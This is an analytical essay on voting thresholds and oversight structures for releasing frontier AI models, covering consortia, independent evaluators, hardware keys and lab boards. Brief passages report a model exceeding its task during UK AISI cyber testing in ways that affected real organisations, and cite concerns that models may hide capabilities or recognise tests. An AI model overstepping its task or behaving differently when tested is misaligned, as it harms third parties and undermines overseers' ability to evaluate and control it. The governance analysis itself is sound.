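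Anthropic had also overlooked a problem with its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous uses. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists other ways the company could be wrong, including that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

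Outsiders sometimes find what a lab has missed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how, in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute's setup contributed to the incident, so outside testing carries risks too.

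Penalties for lying cannot help when the lab believes what it tells the voters. In that case, a higher threshold helps only if some voters have evidence the lab lacks.

### What evaluators can see and publish

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. These outside reviewers had seen material that the public had not.

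*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

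Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which is much less than full access. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Board members who had read only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring, whether their rule required five votes or nine.

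Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After hearing its comments, the reviewers made only minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. Still, a lab with a veto can allow favourable reviews and block the others, so a board that sees only published reviews may get a biased sample.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave up its veto over reports by one group of evaluators, though it can require narrow redactions. Under the terms announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, six METR staff received access similar to an employee's, an arrangement the company compared to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works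 within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

A right to redact can still keep important evidence from the public. From August to October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's full report, the evaluators could publish their overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. The evaluators could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and they listed which important evidence they could and could not discuss. They concluded that the public had to rely on their judgement far more than was ideal.

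A board would also want to know that METR's judgement differed from Anthropic's on whether the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Redactions are not always this important. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of them redacted anything important to its conclusions.

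A consortium could give its voting members the full report and publish a redacted one. This would be difficult if some members were rival developers, because the lab would have the same commercial reason to keep the evidence from them as from the public. The evaluators could instead answer specific questions for the board, such as whether the model had passed a test that the members agreed on in advance. The members would learn less than from the evidence itself, but they would no longer have to rely on the lab's own account.

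Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot do this job because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed these ties, and also that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. These are good reasons not to treat embedded evaluators as regulators, but weaker reasons to do without them, since evaluators who cannot stop a release can still give the people who vote on it better information. A consortium could also appoint and pay the evaluators itself, and bar the lab from voting on whether to dismiss them.

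### Can a higher threshold replace independent evidence?

Suppose, again only for illustration, that a lab conceals the problem in half of all dangerous models and the members have no other evidence. As with an honest mistake in a shared report, no voting threshold helps, and the board approves half of all dangerous models. If an independent evaluator finds 60 percent of the concealed problems and tells the board, the share of dangerous models approved falls to 20 percent.

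Members who distrust a lab could vote no every time. That would stop safe models as well as dangerous ones.

A high threshold is more useful for getting evidence. On a nine-member board with a seven-vote rule, any three members can block a release until an evaluator has reported to the board, whereas under a simple majority it takes five. A lab with a safe model and a launch date would usually rather open its records than lose the vote. This works only if members treat missing evidence as a reason to vote no, and if the board postpones the vote when the lab delays the evaluator's report.

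## Separate thresholds for training, release and stopping in a consortium

If a consortium requires seven votes both to release a model and to stop one, three cautious members can hold up a release, but three careless members can also keep a model running. The consortium can avoid this by setting different thresholds for different decisions, as long as it can tell the decisions apart.

### Using the type of decision in place of the loss

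The fees and limited vetoes that Aidt and Giovannoni propose work only if the losers know before the vote what they will lose. With a new AI model, they may not find out until after it is released.

For such cases, Aidt and Giovannoni suggest sorting decisions by subject, because a court can check the subject of a decision but not the size of a loss. The Danish constitution, for example, has special rules for expropriating property. In their model, extreme losses are more common in one policy area than in another, and the best threshold for each area is again *L*/(*L* + *w*), where *L* is the expected loss in that area alone.

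In the earlier consortium, winners gain 10, while losers lose 10 in 99 percent of releases and 990 in the other 1 percent. Its best single threshold was six votes. If one release in ten publishes a model's weights, and all the extreme losses come from these releases, then a tenth of weight releases are dangerous. The expected loss from a weight release is therefore 108, and the threshold is 92 percent, or all nine votes. Every other release needs only five. If every level of support is equally likely, then by Aidt and Giovannoni's formulas the average gain per member is about 2.3 per decision with separate thresholds, up from 1.7 with a single one. That is about three quarters of the improvement the group would get if it could verify every loss.

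Members who gain from a release will argue that it belongs in the lenient category, and those who lose will argue that it belongs in the strict one. In this example, separate thresholds are worth having only if the loss from settling the question is less than about 0.6 per member. Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites, had a simple method. According to Forethought's overview of international organisations, the chairman of its later board ruled on whether a matter was procedural or substantive, and overruling the chairman took a two-thirds majority.

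An AI consortium could sort decisions by how much computing a training run uses, whether the weights leave the developer's control, or whether a model can use the internet, all of which an outsider can check. A rule like "dangerous models need nine votes" would be much worse, because the members would argue about which models are dangerous.

The lenient category also has to be safe. Aidt and Giovannoni find that if both areas carry some risk of an extreme loss, and that loss is large enough, a single threshold is best. Both thresholds are then so close to unanimity that sorting decisions into categories isn't worth the trouble. Suppose the consortium treats internal use of a model as ordinary, but internal use carries a one in a thousand chance of a loss of 99,000 for each loser. The expected loss is about 109, so internal use should need all nine votes too. Some dangers come before release,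 so a consortium shouldn't put training and internal use in the lenient category just because the public isn't involved yet.

### Requiring each group to approve

Aidt and Giovannoni also ask when a proposal should have to pass separately in each of two groups (a double majority) rather than in a single count of all votes. In their model, the groups are equally large but one is exposed to bigger losses. In a single count, strong support in the safer group can outweigh opposition in the exposed one. Separate counts prevent this, but they also let either group block a proposal that would help the other group more than it would hurt the group blocking it.

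If ordinary losses equal gains and every level of support in each group is equally likely, their condition for preferring separate counts simplifies to

*L*ₑ ≥ 2*L*ₛ + *w*

where *L*ₑ is the expected loss of a loser in the exposed group and *L*ₛ that of a loser in the safer group. If winners gain 10 and losers in the safer group lose 10, those in the exposed group must lose at least 30.

Suppose they lose 60. The best single threshold is then 78 percent of all members, which gives an average gain of 0.33 per member. The best separate thresholds, 33 percent of the safer group and 81 percent of the exposed group, raise the average gain to 0.42. Weighted voting would raise it to 0.48 if each exposed member had seven votes and each safer member two, with the threshold still at 78 percent of all votes.

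So a double majority is not the most efficient way to protect an exposed group whose losses everyone can estimate. But it lets the group keep its blocking power even if the consortium later admits many safer members, who would dilute the group's share of a weighted vote.

Aidt and Giovannoni think their results support national vetoes in the European Union on foreign policy and defence, where interests differ sharply, but not on immigration. By the same reasoning, an AI consortium might require separate approval from states with weak cyberdefences for a model with strong hacking skills, but not for one that designs proteins.

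### Should it take fewer votes to stop than to start?

In the nine-member example, requiring seven votes to start a release and three to stop it applies the same standard to both decisions. A different standard makes sense only if something has changed since the release began.

One thing that changes is the cost of stopping. Suppose stopping would save each member who wants it a loss of 30.

| What stopping costs each of the other members | Share needed to stop | Votes out of nine |
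|---|---|---|
| 1, for a short pause | 3% | 1 |
| 10, for a cancelled release | 25% | 3 |
| 30, if customers already rely on the model | 50% | 5 |
| 60, if essential services rely on it | 67% | 6 |

Pausing a training run loses little work, because developers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from the latest one. A consortium could therefore let one member pause a run for two weeks, three members extend the pause, and five cancel the run. It would have to prevent the same member from calling one pause after another, which would amount to a permanent veto. A short pause helps only if the members use the time to find and fix the problem.

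Being able to stop a model also affects how many votes it should take to start it. If three members could shut down a service quickly enough to limit their losses to 10 each, the threshold for launching it would fall from seven votes to five. Members can't shut down published weights, so their only protection is the threshold for releasing them.

For irreversible steps, a consortium could require two votes some time apart. If it has nine honest members who are each right 70 percent of the time, and approval takes six votes, a single vote would lead it to approve 2.5 percent of unsafe models and refuse 27 percent of safe ones. With a second vote based on new and independent evidence, it would approve only 0.06 percent of unsafe models but refuse 47 percent of safe ones. A single vote with a threshold of eight would be about as strict on unsafe models, but the consortium would refuse 80 percent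 of safe ones.

However, giving members the option to wait can backfire. *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions* (Messner and Polborn, 2008) models voters who gradually learn whether an irreversible project would benefit them, and who can approve it now or postpone the decision. The best rule is a supermajority, but it can lead voters to immediately approve a project that they would have postponed under a simple majority. One possible reason is that voters who expect to have trouble winning a later vote prefer to approve the project now. The later version, *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner, 2012), adds that the group may be better off if it cannot postpone the decision.

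Delay also does harm, and *On the Optimal Majority Rule* accounts for this in a model where a large committee considers random proposals one at a time until one gets enough votes. The best threshold equals the probability that a given member does better than average under a proposal. If each member has a 75 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 25 percent chance of losing 30, the average is zero and the best threshold is 75 percent, the same as in the nine-member example. A lab's board would be in a similar position if the lab kept proposing safer versions of a release.

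### When a rival might release first

The case for blocking a release is weaker when a rival may soon release an equally harmful model anyway. If the chance of that is even, blocking the consortium's model saves each loser only 15 on average, while each winner still gives up 10. The threshold falls to 60 percent, or six votes, so the original release with six winners would pass. If the chance is two thirds, five votes are enough.

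This argument is easy to abuse, because members who want a release have an incentive to exaggerate how close the rival is. It also assumes that the rival's plans don't depend on the consortium's. If the rival is hurrying because the consortium is, a release may bring the rival's harmful model sooner. Two models that might escape human control are also more dangerous than one, so the rival's release would not make the consortium's harmless.

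Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a leading developer may need to slow down at a critical moment to test its safeguards, but is less able to do so if competitors are close enough to overtake it. A rule that makes it easy to pause is therefore most useful to a consortium that has a large lead or whose rivals have agreed to pause too.

### The threshold for changing the rules

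If five of the nine members can amend the rules, they can replace the seven-vote threshold with a five-vote one and then pass the release. Amending a threshold should therefore take at least as many votes as the threshold requires. The same applies to changes that can have the same effect, such as admitting new members, reallocating votes or moving a type of decision to a category with a lower threshold.

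Aidt and Giovannoni derive a specific amendment threshold. In their model, a reform can impose a small loss *y* or a large loss *z* on those it hurts. If the rules allow reforms with large losses, the losers may be able to provoke a crisis, for instance by threatening violence, and a successful crisis blocks every reform. Nobody can describe in advance, precisely enough for a court, when such a crisis is possible.

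The best constitution that people can amend then lets reforms with small losses pass at the usual majority of *y*/(*y* + *w*), and bans reforms with large losses unless a majority of *z*/(*z* + *w*) lifts the ban. If winners gain *w* = 10, small losses are *y* = 10 and large losses are *z* = 30, a board of nine needs five votes to pass an ordinary reform and seven to lift the ban. Seven winners will lift the ban when no crisis is possible, but they prefer to keep it when a crisis would probably succeed, because lifting it would risk losing the ordinary reforms as well.

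An AI consortium could face a crisis if a threatened state could sabotage data centres or cut off the chip supply. Aidt and Giovannoni caution that members who amend the rules already know whether they are winners or losers, so the new rules will favour whoever has the votes.

An amendment threshold can also be too high. The 85 percent requirement at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also applies to changing how many votes each country has. Forethought's overview says that the United States has too many votes and China and Europe have too few, but reports that the requirement is currently blocking changes.

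### Forethought's plan for an international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies several of these ideas to a consortium of governments. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong and offers them for others to criticise.

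The plan's nine founding members are the United States, its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project hires one or more companies to develop AGI, and members agree not to train models above a certain size outside the project without its permission.

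Votes depend on equity. The United States receives 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15 percent. Another 10 percent is for all countries in good standing, meaning those that follow the project's rules on training and don't attack its members. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but only countries can vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders can block one. The four chip-making countries could do this together, as could the four Five Eyes countries other than the United States. The United States could do it alone, because no proposal can reach two thirds of the votes without it.

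This double majority gives America's allies real power over the decisions it covers. The draft treaty lists nine of them:

- which lab to hire
- limits on the goals and values that developers give the AI
- when to deploy a model
- when to release its weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- whether to exclude a country that wants to join
- whether a non-member is in good standing
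- treaty amendments
- enforcement

The list does not include starting a training run. It may be incomplete, since the draft introduces it with the word "include", but the draft leaves all other decisions to a simple majority. On a plain reading, the United States alone could start a training run, and the other founders could not vote to stop it. They would have some indirect control, because a policy on safe development needs two thirds of the votes and could set conditions for training. But a policy written in advance may not cover what a new model can do.

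This gap is serious because the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and would eventually build superintelligence. Much of the danger would come before the founders voted on deployment. They could close the gap by making large training runs a major decision and letting four founders pause a run.

The plan does give the other founders some physical control. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and decrypting the model's weights would require two thirds of the founders, if this is technically feasible. Forethought intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project. The plan doesn't specify whether each founder could use a kill switch alone. If so, any one of the nine countries could stop a run, whatever the vote. The draft treaty leaves out both the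 kill switches and the encryption.

### How many votes would the United States have?

The plan's summary gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, but the draft treaty gives it 52 percent of the equity. The two differ if some equity carries no votes. Companies and individuals cannot vote, and unsold shares presumably carry no votes either. It is also unclear whether countries that receive equity just for being in good standing can vote with it, since the treaty describes influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

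| Equity that carries votes | American share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% |

In the last two cases, the United States has more than two thirds of the votes by itself. Under the plan's summary, it would still need five other founders to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. Under the treaty, the United States could therefore deploy a model, release its weights or amend the treaty without anyone else's agreement. It would reach two thirds of the votes once companies and individuals held 22 percent of the equity, and it might have more than two thirds even before anyone bought shares.

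If all the equity carries votes, a single founder with an average share could instead block a major decision, unless countries outside the founding group supported it. The United States needs another 14.7 percentage points, and the other eight founders have only 15 between them, or about 1.9 each on average.

Forethought probably intended neither result. The treaty could avoid both by fixing the American share of the votes rather than of the equity, and by including the count of founders.

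Even with these corrections, the double majority would protect founders rather than the countries with the most to lose. The plan invites China to join as a non-founder, but China's votes could not block a major decision even if it bought all 23 percent. Forethought acknowledges that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

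### How the original Intelsat voted

Forethought modelled its plan on Intelsat, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, which was well ahead in satellite technology, accepted some limits on its control in return for a diplomatic success against the Soviet Union. Each member's share of the vote depended on its estimated use of the system, and the United States began with 60.1 percent.

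The founding treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required the governing committee to seek unanimity and, failing that, to decide by a majority of votes cast. Fourteen kinds of decision could pass only if the members in favor held a combined share at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's, which initially meant 72.6 percent. The United States was the largest member, and the others held 39.9 percent between them, so none of these decisions could pass without it.

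The other members needed more than 27.4 of their 39.9 points, or over two thirds of the non-American vote, to block the United States. That is weaker protection than in Forethought's plan, where half of the other eight founders can block a major decision. But Intelsat's list of important decisions was better in that it included the type of satellite, the main budget categories, large contracts and launches. The closest equivalents for AI are a model's design, the money for a training run and the release.

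Intelsat also had a threshold that fell over time. If the committee had not agreed within 60 days on certain matters, including launches and contracts for the initial system, the extra 12.5 points dropped to 8.5, which Forethought says was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. European countries could therefore delay these decisions but not block them forever. An AI consortium could use a falling threshold when a delay gives evaluators time to finish their work. It would be a poor rule for releasing weights, because a minority with a serious objection would lose its protection after 60 days.

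The quorum was a less obvious safeguard. The members at a meeting together had to hold at least 8.5 points more than the largest member's share, so the United States could win any ordinary vote but could not hold a meeting alone.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, reached every continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. This shows that a consortium with unequal votes can build an important technology quickly. Intelsat's record is weaker evidence about voting thresholds, because the members made most decisions unanimously. Satellites were also far less dangerous than AGI would be, and outvoted members mainly risked money and contracts.

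The 1964 treaty was temporary. It required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, with the goal of having them in force by the start of 1970. They took effect only in February 1973. Until then the old rules continued, and new members could not reduce the American share below 50.5 percent. The permanent rules capped that share at 40 percent. A major decision by the new board needed either two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, so the United States could not block one alone.

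Forethought's AGI treaty is also temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But it doesn't specify what happens if members miss the deadline. In the 1960s, the American lead in satellites was widely expected to shrink. Forethought notes that if American dominance in AI grows instead, the United States may be less willing to give up later control in exchange for a quick agreement.

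### Who can block at other organisations

The number of votes needed to pass a proposal determines who can block it, but some organisations have changed who can block a proposal without changing the number of votes needed to pass it. The table uses the thresholds in Forethought's overview.

| Body and decision | Needed to pass | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, investment decisions | 70% of votes | More than 30% of votes |
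| IMF, amendments and changes to voting shares | 85% of votes | More than 15%, which only the United States has |
| EU Council, most laws proposed by the European Commission | 55% of countries, with 65% of the population | 13 of the 27 countries, or at least four with more than 35% of the population |
| World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, amendments | Three fifths of members, with four fifths of votes | More than two fifths of members, or more than a fifth of votes |
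| International Seabed Authority, substantive decisions of its Council | Two thirds of members, and each of four groups | More than a third of members, or most of one group |

The EU's four-country rule prevents the three largest members from blocking a law by themselves. Intelsat had a similar exception for decisions backed by all but three governors. The IMF has no such rule, so the United States can block any reduction in its own power. An AI consortium could keep a high threshold for amendments but require at least two or three members to block one.

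A powerful state might then refuse to join. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, gives separate approval rights to large consumers of minerals, investors in mining, exporters and developing countries. This is close to what Aidt and Giovannoni recommend when groups face very different losses. But the United States wanted weighted voting and stayed out. If the leading AI power stayed out of the consortium, the thresholds would not apply to the most dangerous models.

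Forethought finds that organisations usually keep their strictest rules for money, security and amendments. The EU Council requires unanimity on tax and security, and the ITER fusion project requires it for the budget. A frontier training run is expensive and carries serious security risks, so treating the decision to start one as routine would be unusual.

The World Trade Organization also protects minorities by exempting members from any amendment to their obligations that they reject. This would not work for the release of an AI model, because a state that refuses to use the model could still suffer cyberattacks by people who do.

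### Voting rules built into AI chips

A consortium's vote matters only if its members obey it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes AI chips that would enforce the rules themselves. States would hold cryptographic keys, and the chips would accept new rules only if enough states signed them.

In the basic design, a small group of major states, called approvers, must all sign any new rule. The rules expire after a set period, such as three months, and the chips stop working if the rules aren't renewed. Only a majority of the approvers is needed to extend the existing rules. If extensions also had to be unanimous, one approver could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign, and could demand concessions for its signature.

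The extension threshold can also be too low. If one approver could extend the rules alone, it might agree to a stricter rule in public, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder. But with only three approvers, two could still threaten to let the rules expire unless the third gave in.

Unanimity here protects the least cautious state, because each new restriction needs that state's signature. The same threshold would be very restrictive if the chips banned everything by default and members voted on what to allow. A consortium could require fewer signatures to tighten the rules than to loosen them. The analysis describes a ratchet in the opposite direction, which only lets rules become more permissive. This would protect chip owners from abusive new rules but would often be unreasonable, because governments could not add restrictions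 when they discovered new dangers.

The main alternative to unanimous approval is *k*-of-*n* voting, in which a new rule needs *k* of the *n* votes and some states may have more votes than others. The analysis predicts that major states will insist on enough votes to block a rule alone. That takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, not *n* − *k* as the analysis states. If a rule needs seven of nine votes, a state with two votes cannot stop the other seven from passing it, so it needs three. States that feared becoming too weak to resist a dominant power might accept less than a veto, since a supermajority could then restrain that power.

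The chips could also separate training from use. Chips for AI research would need the approvers' continued consent, while chips that run existing models would fall back on basic rules that allow ordinary use but not research. A deadlock would then halt new development without shutting down services that people depend on. Separate thresholds for stopping should be designed to achieve this result, but according to the analysis, such fallback rules would probably be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

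### Shareholders instead of member states

Bostrom's alternative, open global investment, needs no consortium of governments. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world would buy their shares. Bostrom argues that property rights and company law may be more reliable and quicker to use than a new treaty because they are already well established. Foreign investors would have less reason to race against or sabotage a project they partly owned, and influential American investors would oppose any attempt by their government to seize it.

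The proposal has no special thresholds for training or release. The company would decide, and its host country's government could block a product or halt the development of more advanced models. In the American version, the US government could therefore stop a dangerous project by itself, but minority stakeholders abroad could not.

Foreign shareholders might have little say even with a large investment. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and a limit of perhaps 20 percent of the shares for any one country. If founders held 0.1 percent of the shares, with 1,000 votes each, and all other shares had one vote each, the founders would have just over half the votes. Bostrom would prefer to distribute voting rights widely, and suggests reserving the shares with more votes partly for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible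 AI.

Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but points out that they would have none over a purely American government project. Charities and governments could buy shares for them.

Bostrom does include a way for other countries to stop the data centres. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, any six countries could shut them down. This is meant to protect investors if the United States tries to take over the company. It would be hard to use as a safety measure, since three countries that expected to lose 30 each would have to persuade three more before they could stop the data centres.

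## Who can approve or block a model at today's labs

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX do not appear to publish a voting threshold for training or releasing a model. Their published thresholds cover shareholder votes, the choice of directors and changes to company charters. These rules can affect model decisions indirectly, because directors can replace the executives who make them, but they are of little use to someone who objects to a release planned for next week.

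### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic became a public company on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the listing put an unusual experiment in corporate governance on display. Two small groups share control of the company.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share, Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic.

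The other group is the seven co-founders. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the revised prospectus gives a company they own, Founder LLC, a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority decides. Four founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined, however many shares the public buys. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that strategic partners mostly hold stock with no general voting rights.

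The trust's majority on the board depends on a director it can't appoint alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust alone elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

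The founders can choose three directors and may be able to veto the trust's choice for the deciding seat. If that seat were empty and the board split three to three, a proposal would normally fail. This includes a proposal to halt a release that management had already approved, so the release would go ahead.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. That would slow an investor takeover of the board.

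### Who decides on an Anthropic model

Anthropic has called the trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

That probably overstates the trust's power. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, studied the company's charter before the listing and found that the trust had no veto over safety decisions, though it had a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions. According to NDTV Profit's account of the prospectus, the trust acts by electing and removing directors and cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. To stop a release that management wanted, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace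 them and hope the new ones acted in time.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether the company had enough safeguards to go ahead with a model. They had to share their decision with the board and the trust before acting on it, but didn't need approval from either. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. Fried and Reiter cite a Wall Street Journal report that the company would also no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released one that was as good or better.

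The board now has a safety and risk committee. KSL names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, but mentions no power to veto a release. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. This is a good test because a pause is easy to accept when the company is ahead of its targets and no customers are waiting.

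Before the listing, the charter did include a supermajority rule for the board. Some decisions needed approval from either a director chosen by certain investors or at least 61 percent of all directors (five of seven), so the trust's four directors could not make them alone. Fried and Reiter could not determine which decisions the rule covered, because the list was in a private agreement with investors. The list might have included model releases, but such agreements usually deal with financial matters.

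### The vote needed to remove the trust

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders has been able to override the trust by changing it without the trustees' consent. The trust's designers call this power a "failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), while Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch.

The figure of 85 percent comes from an earlier version of the company's certificate of incorporation, which the author of AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* obtained from the state of Delaware. From November 2025, changing the trust's special share required one of two shareholder votes:

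- 85 percent of all general voting power, leaving out the trust's own share
- 75 percent of the founders' voting stock, half of the first series of preferred stock, and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock

The second route resembles a double majority with a third count added. The founders could block a change under this route if they voted together, even when their combined stake was far below 15 percent.

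AI Lab Watch also found that such an amendment needed the support of 75 percent of the board, or six directors on a board of seven. With four directors elected by the trust, at least three of those four would have had to support weakening it.

That makes the kill switch look almost unusable, but shareholders may have had another way to use it. The trust also has a founding agreement, which Anthropic has not published. AI Lab Watch suggests that the company's description of the failsafe may refer to this agreement, which could set different thresholds and not require a board vote. This would explain why Fried and Reiter still described the exact supermajority as undisclosed in May 2026.

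It is unclear whether the 85 percent rule still applies after the listing. The second route depended on votes by holders of preferred stock, so it must have been changed or dropped if, as NDTV Profit reports, the new structure has five classes of common stock. News coverage of the prospectus describes what happens if the trust's share ceases to exist but does not mention an 85 percent vote.

If the rule survived, its effect would depend on whether the founders' special share counts toward the 85 percent threshold. If it does, nobody could reach the threshold without the founders, who would themselves need about 70 percent of everyone else's votes. If it doesn't, any group with more than 15 percent of the remaining votes could protect the trust.

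Fried and Reiter expected new share sales to dilute the founders and make it harder for them to block the kill switch. But the listing may have made it easier by giving the founders 50.1 percent of general votes. If so, investors could no longer discipline the trust on their own, and the trust's independence would depend mostly on the founders.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

The power to block a model is clearer at OpenAI. Since October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business, a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit). Before allowing this structure, the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions, which Fried and Reiter describe in detail.

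The foundation appoints every director of the business and can remove any of them. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any year, but only with two thirds of the votes the foundation does not hold, and the foundation can then choose the replacements. When the structure took effect, the foundation owned 26 percent of the business, Microsoft 27 percent, and other investors and staff 47 percent. If each share had one vote, such a removal needed the votes of 49.3 of the 74 percent held outside the foundation. The other investors and staff held only 47 percent, so Microsoft could block it alone.

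The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. Its chair must be a foundation director who does not sit on the board of the business. On safety and security issues, the business's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI has not published the full powers of its Safety and Security Committee, and no voting rule for it appears to be public. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the committee had four members. Two objectors could therefore block a release if it needed majority approval, but not if it went ahead unless a majority voted to halt it.

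Most decisions probably never reach that point. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision about deployment. A release therefore needs one person's approval, though the committee oversees the process and can overrule that person if it learns of a problem in time.

The committee's independence is also open to question. In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried points out that nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, selected the current board. The attorneys general can intervene if the committee neglects its duties, but Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, means or political influence to do so effectively.

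### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft have also had a joint Deployment Safety Board. In its *AI Safety Policies* (2023), Microsoft wrote that they set up the board's processes in 2021, and that the board reviewed models above agreed capability levels, including GPT-4, before release.

This joint review of releases by two organisations is the closest any of these labs has come to the consortium in the nine-member example. Neither company seems to have published who sat on the board, how many votes a release needed, or whether each company had a veto. The board's current status is also unclear. Fried and Reiter describe the 2025 restructuring at length but do not include the board among the safeguards they attribute to it.

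The joint board's early history shows that people can bypass an approval rule. *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that nobody told OpenAI's directors. Altman also told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof, it turned out that the joint board had approved only one.

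A higher threshold would not have prevented either problem, because there was no vote in the first case and the directors had wrong information about the result in the second. The simplest remedy is for the approving body to send its decision directly to the board and to the staff who can switch the model on.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

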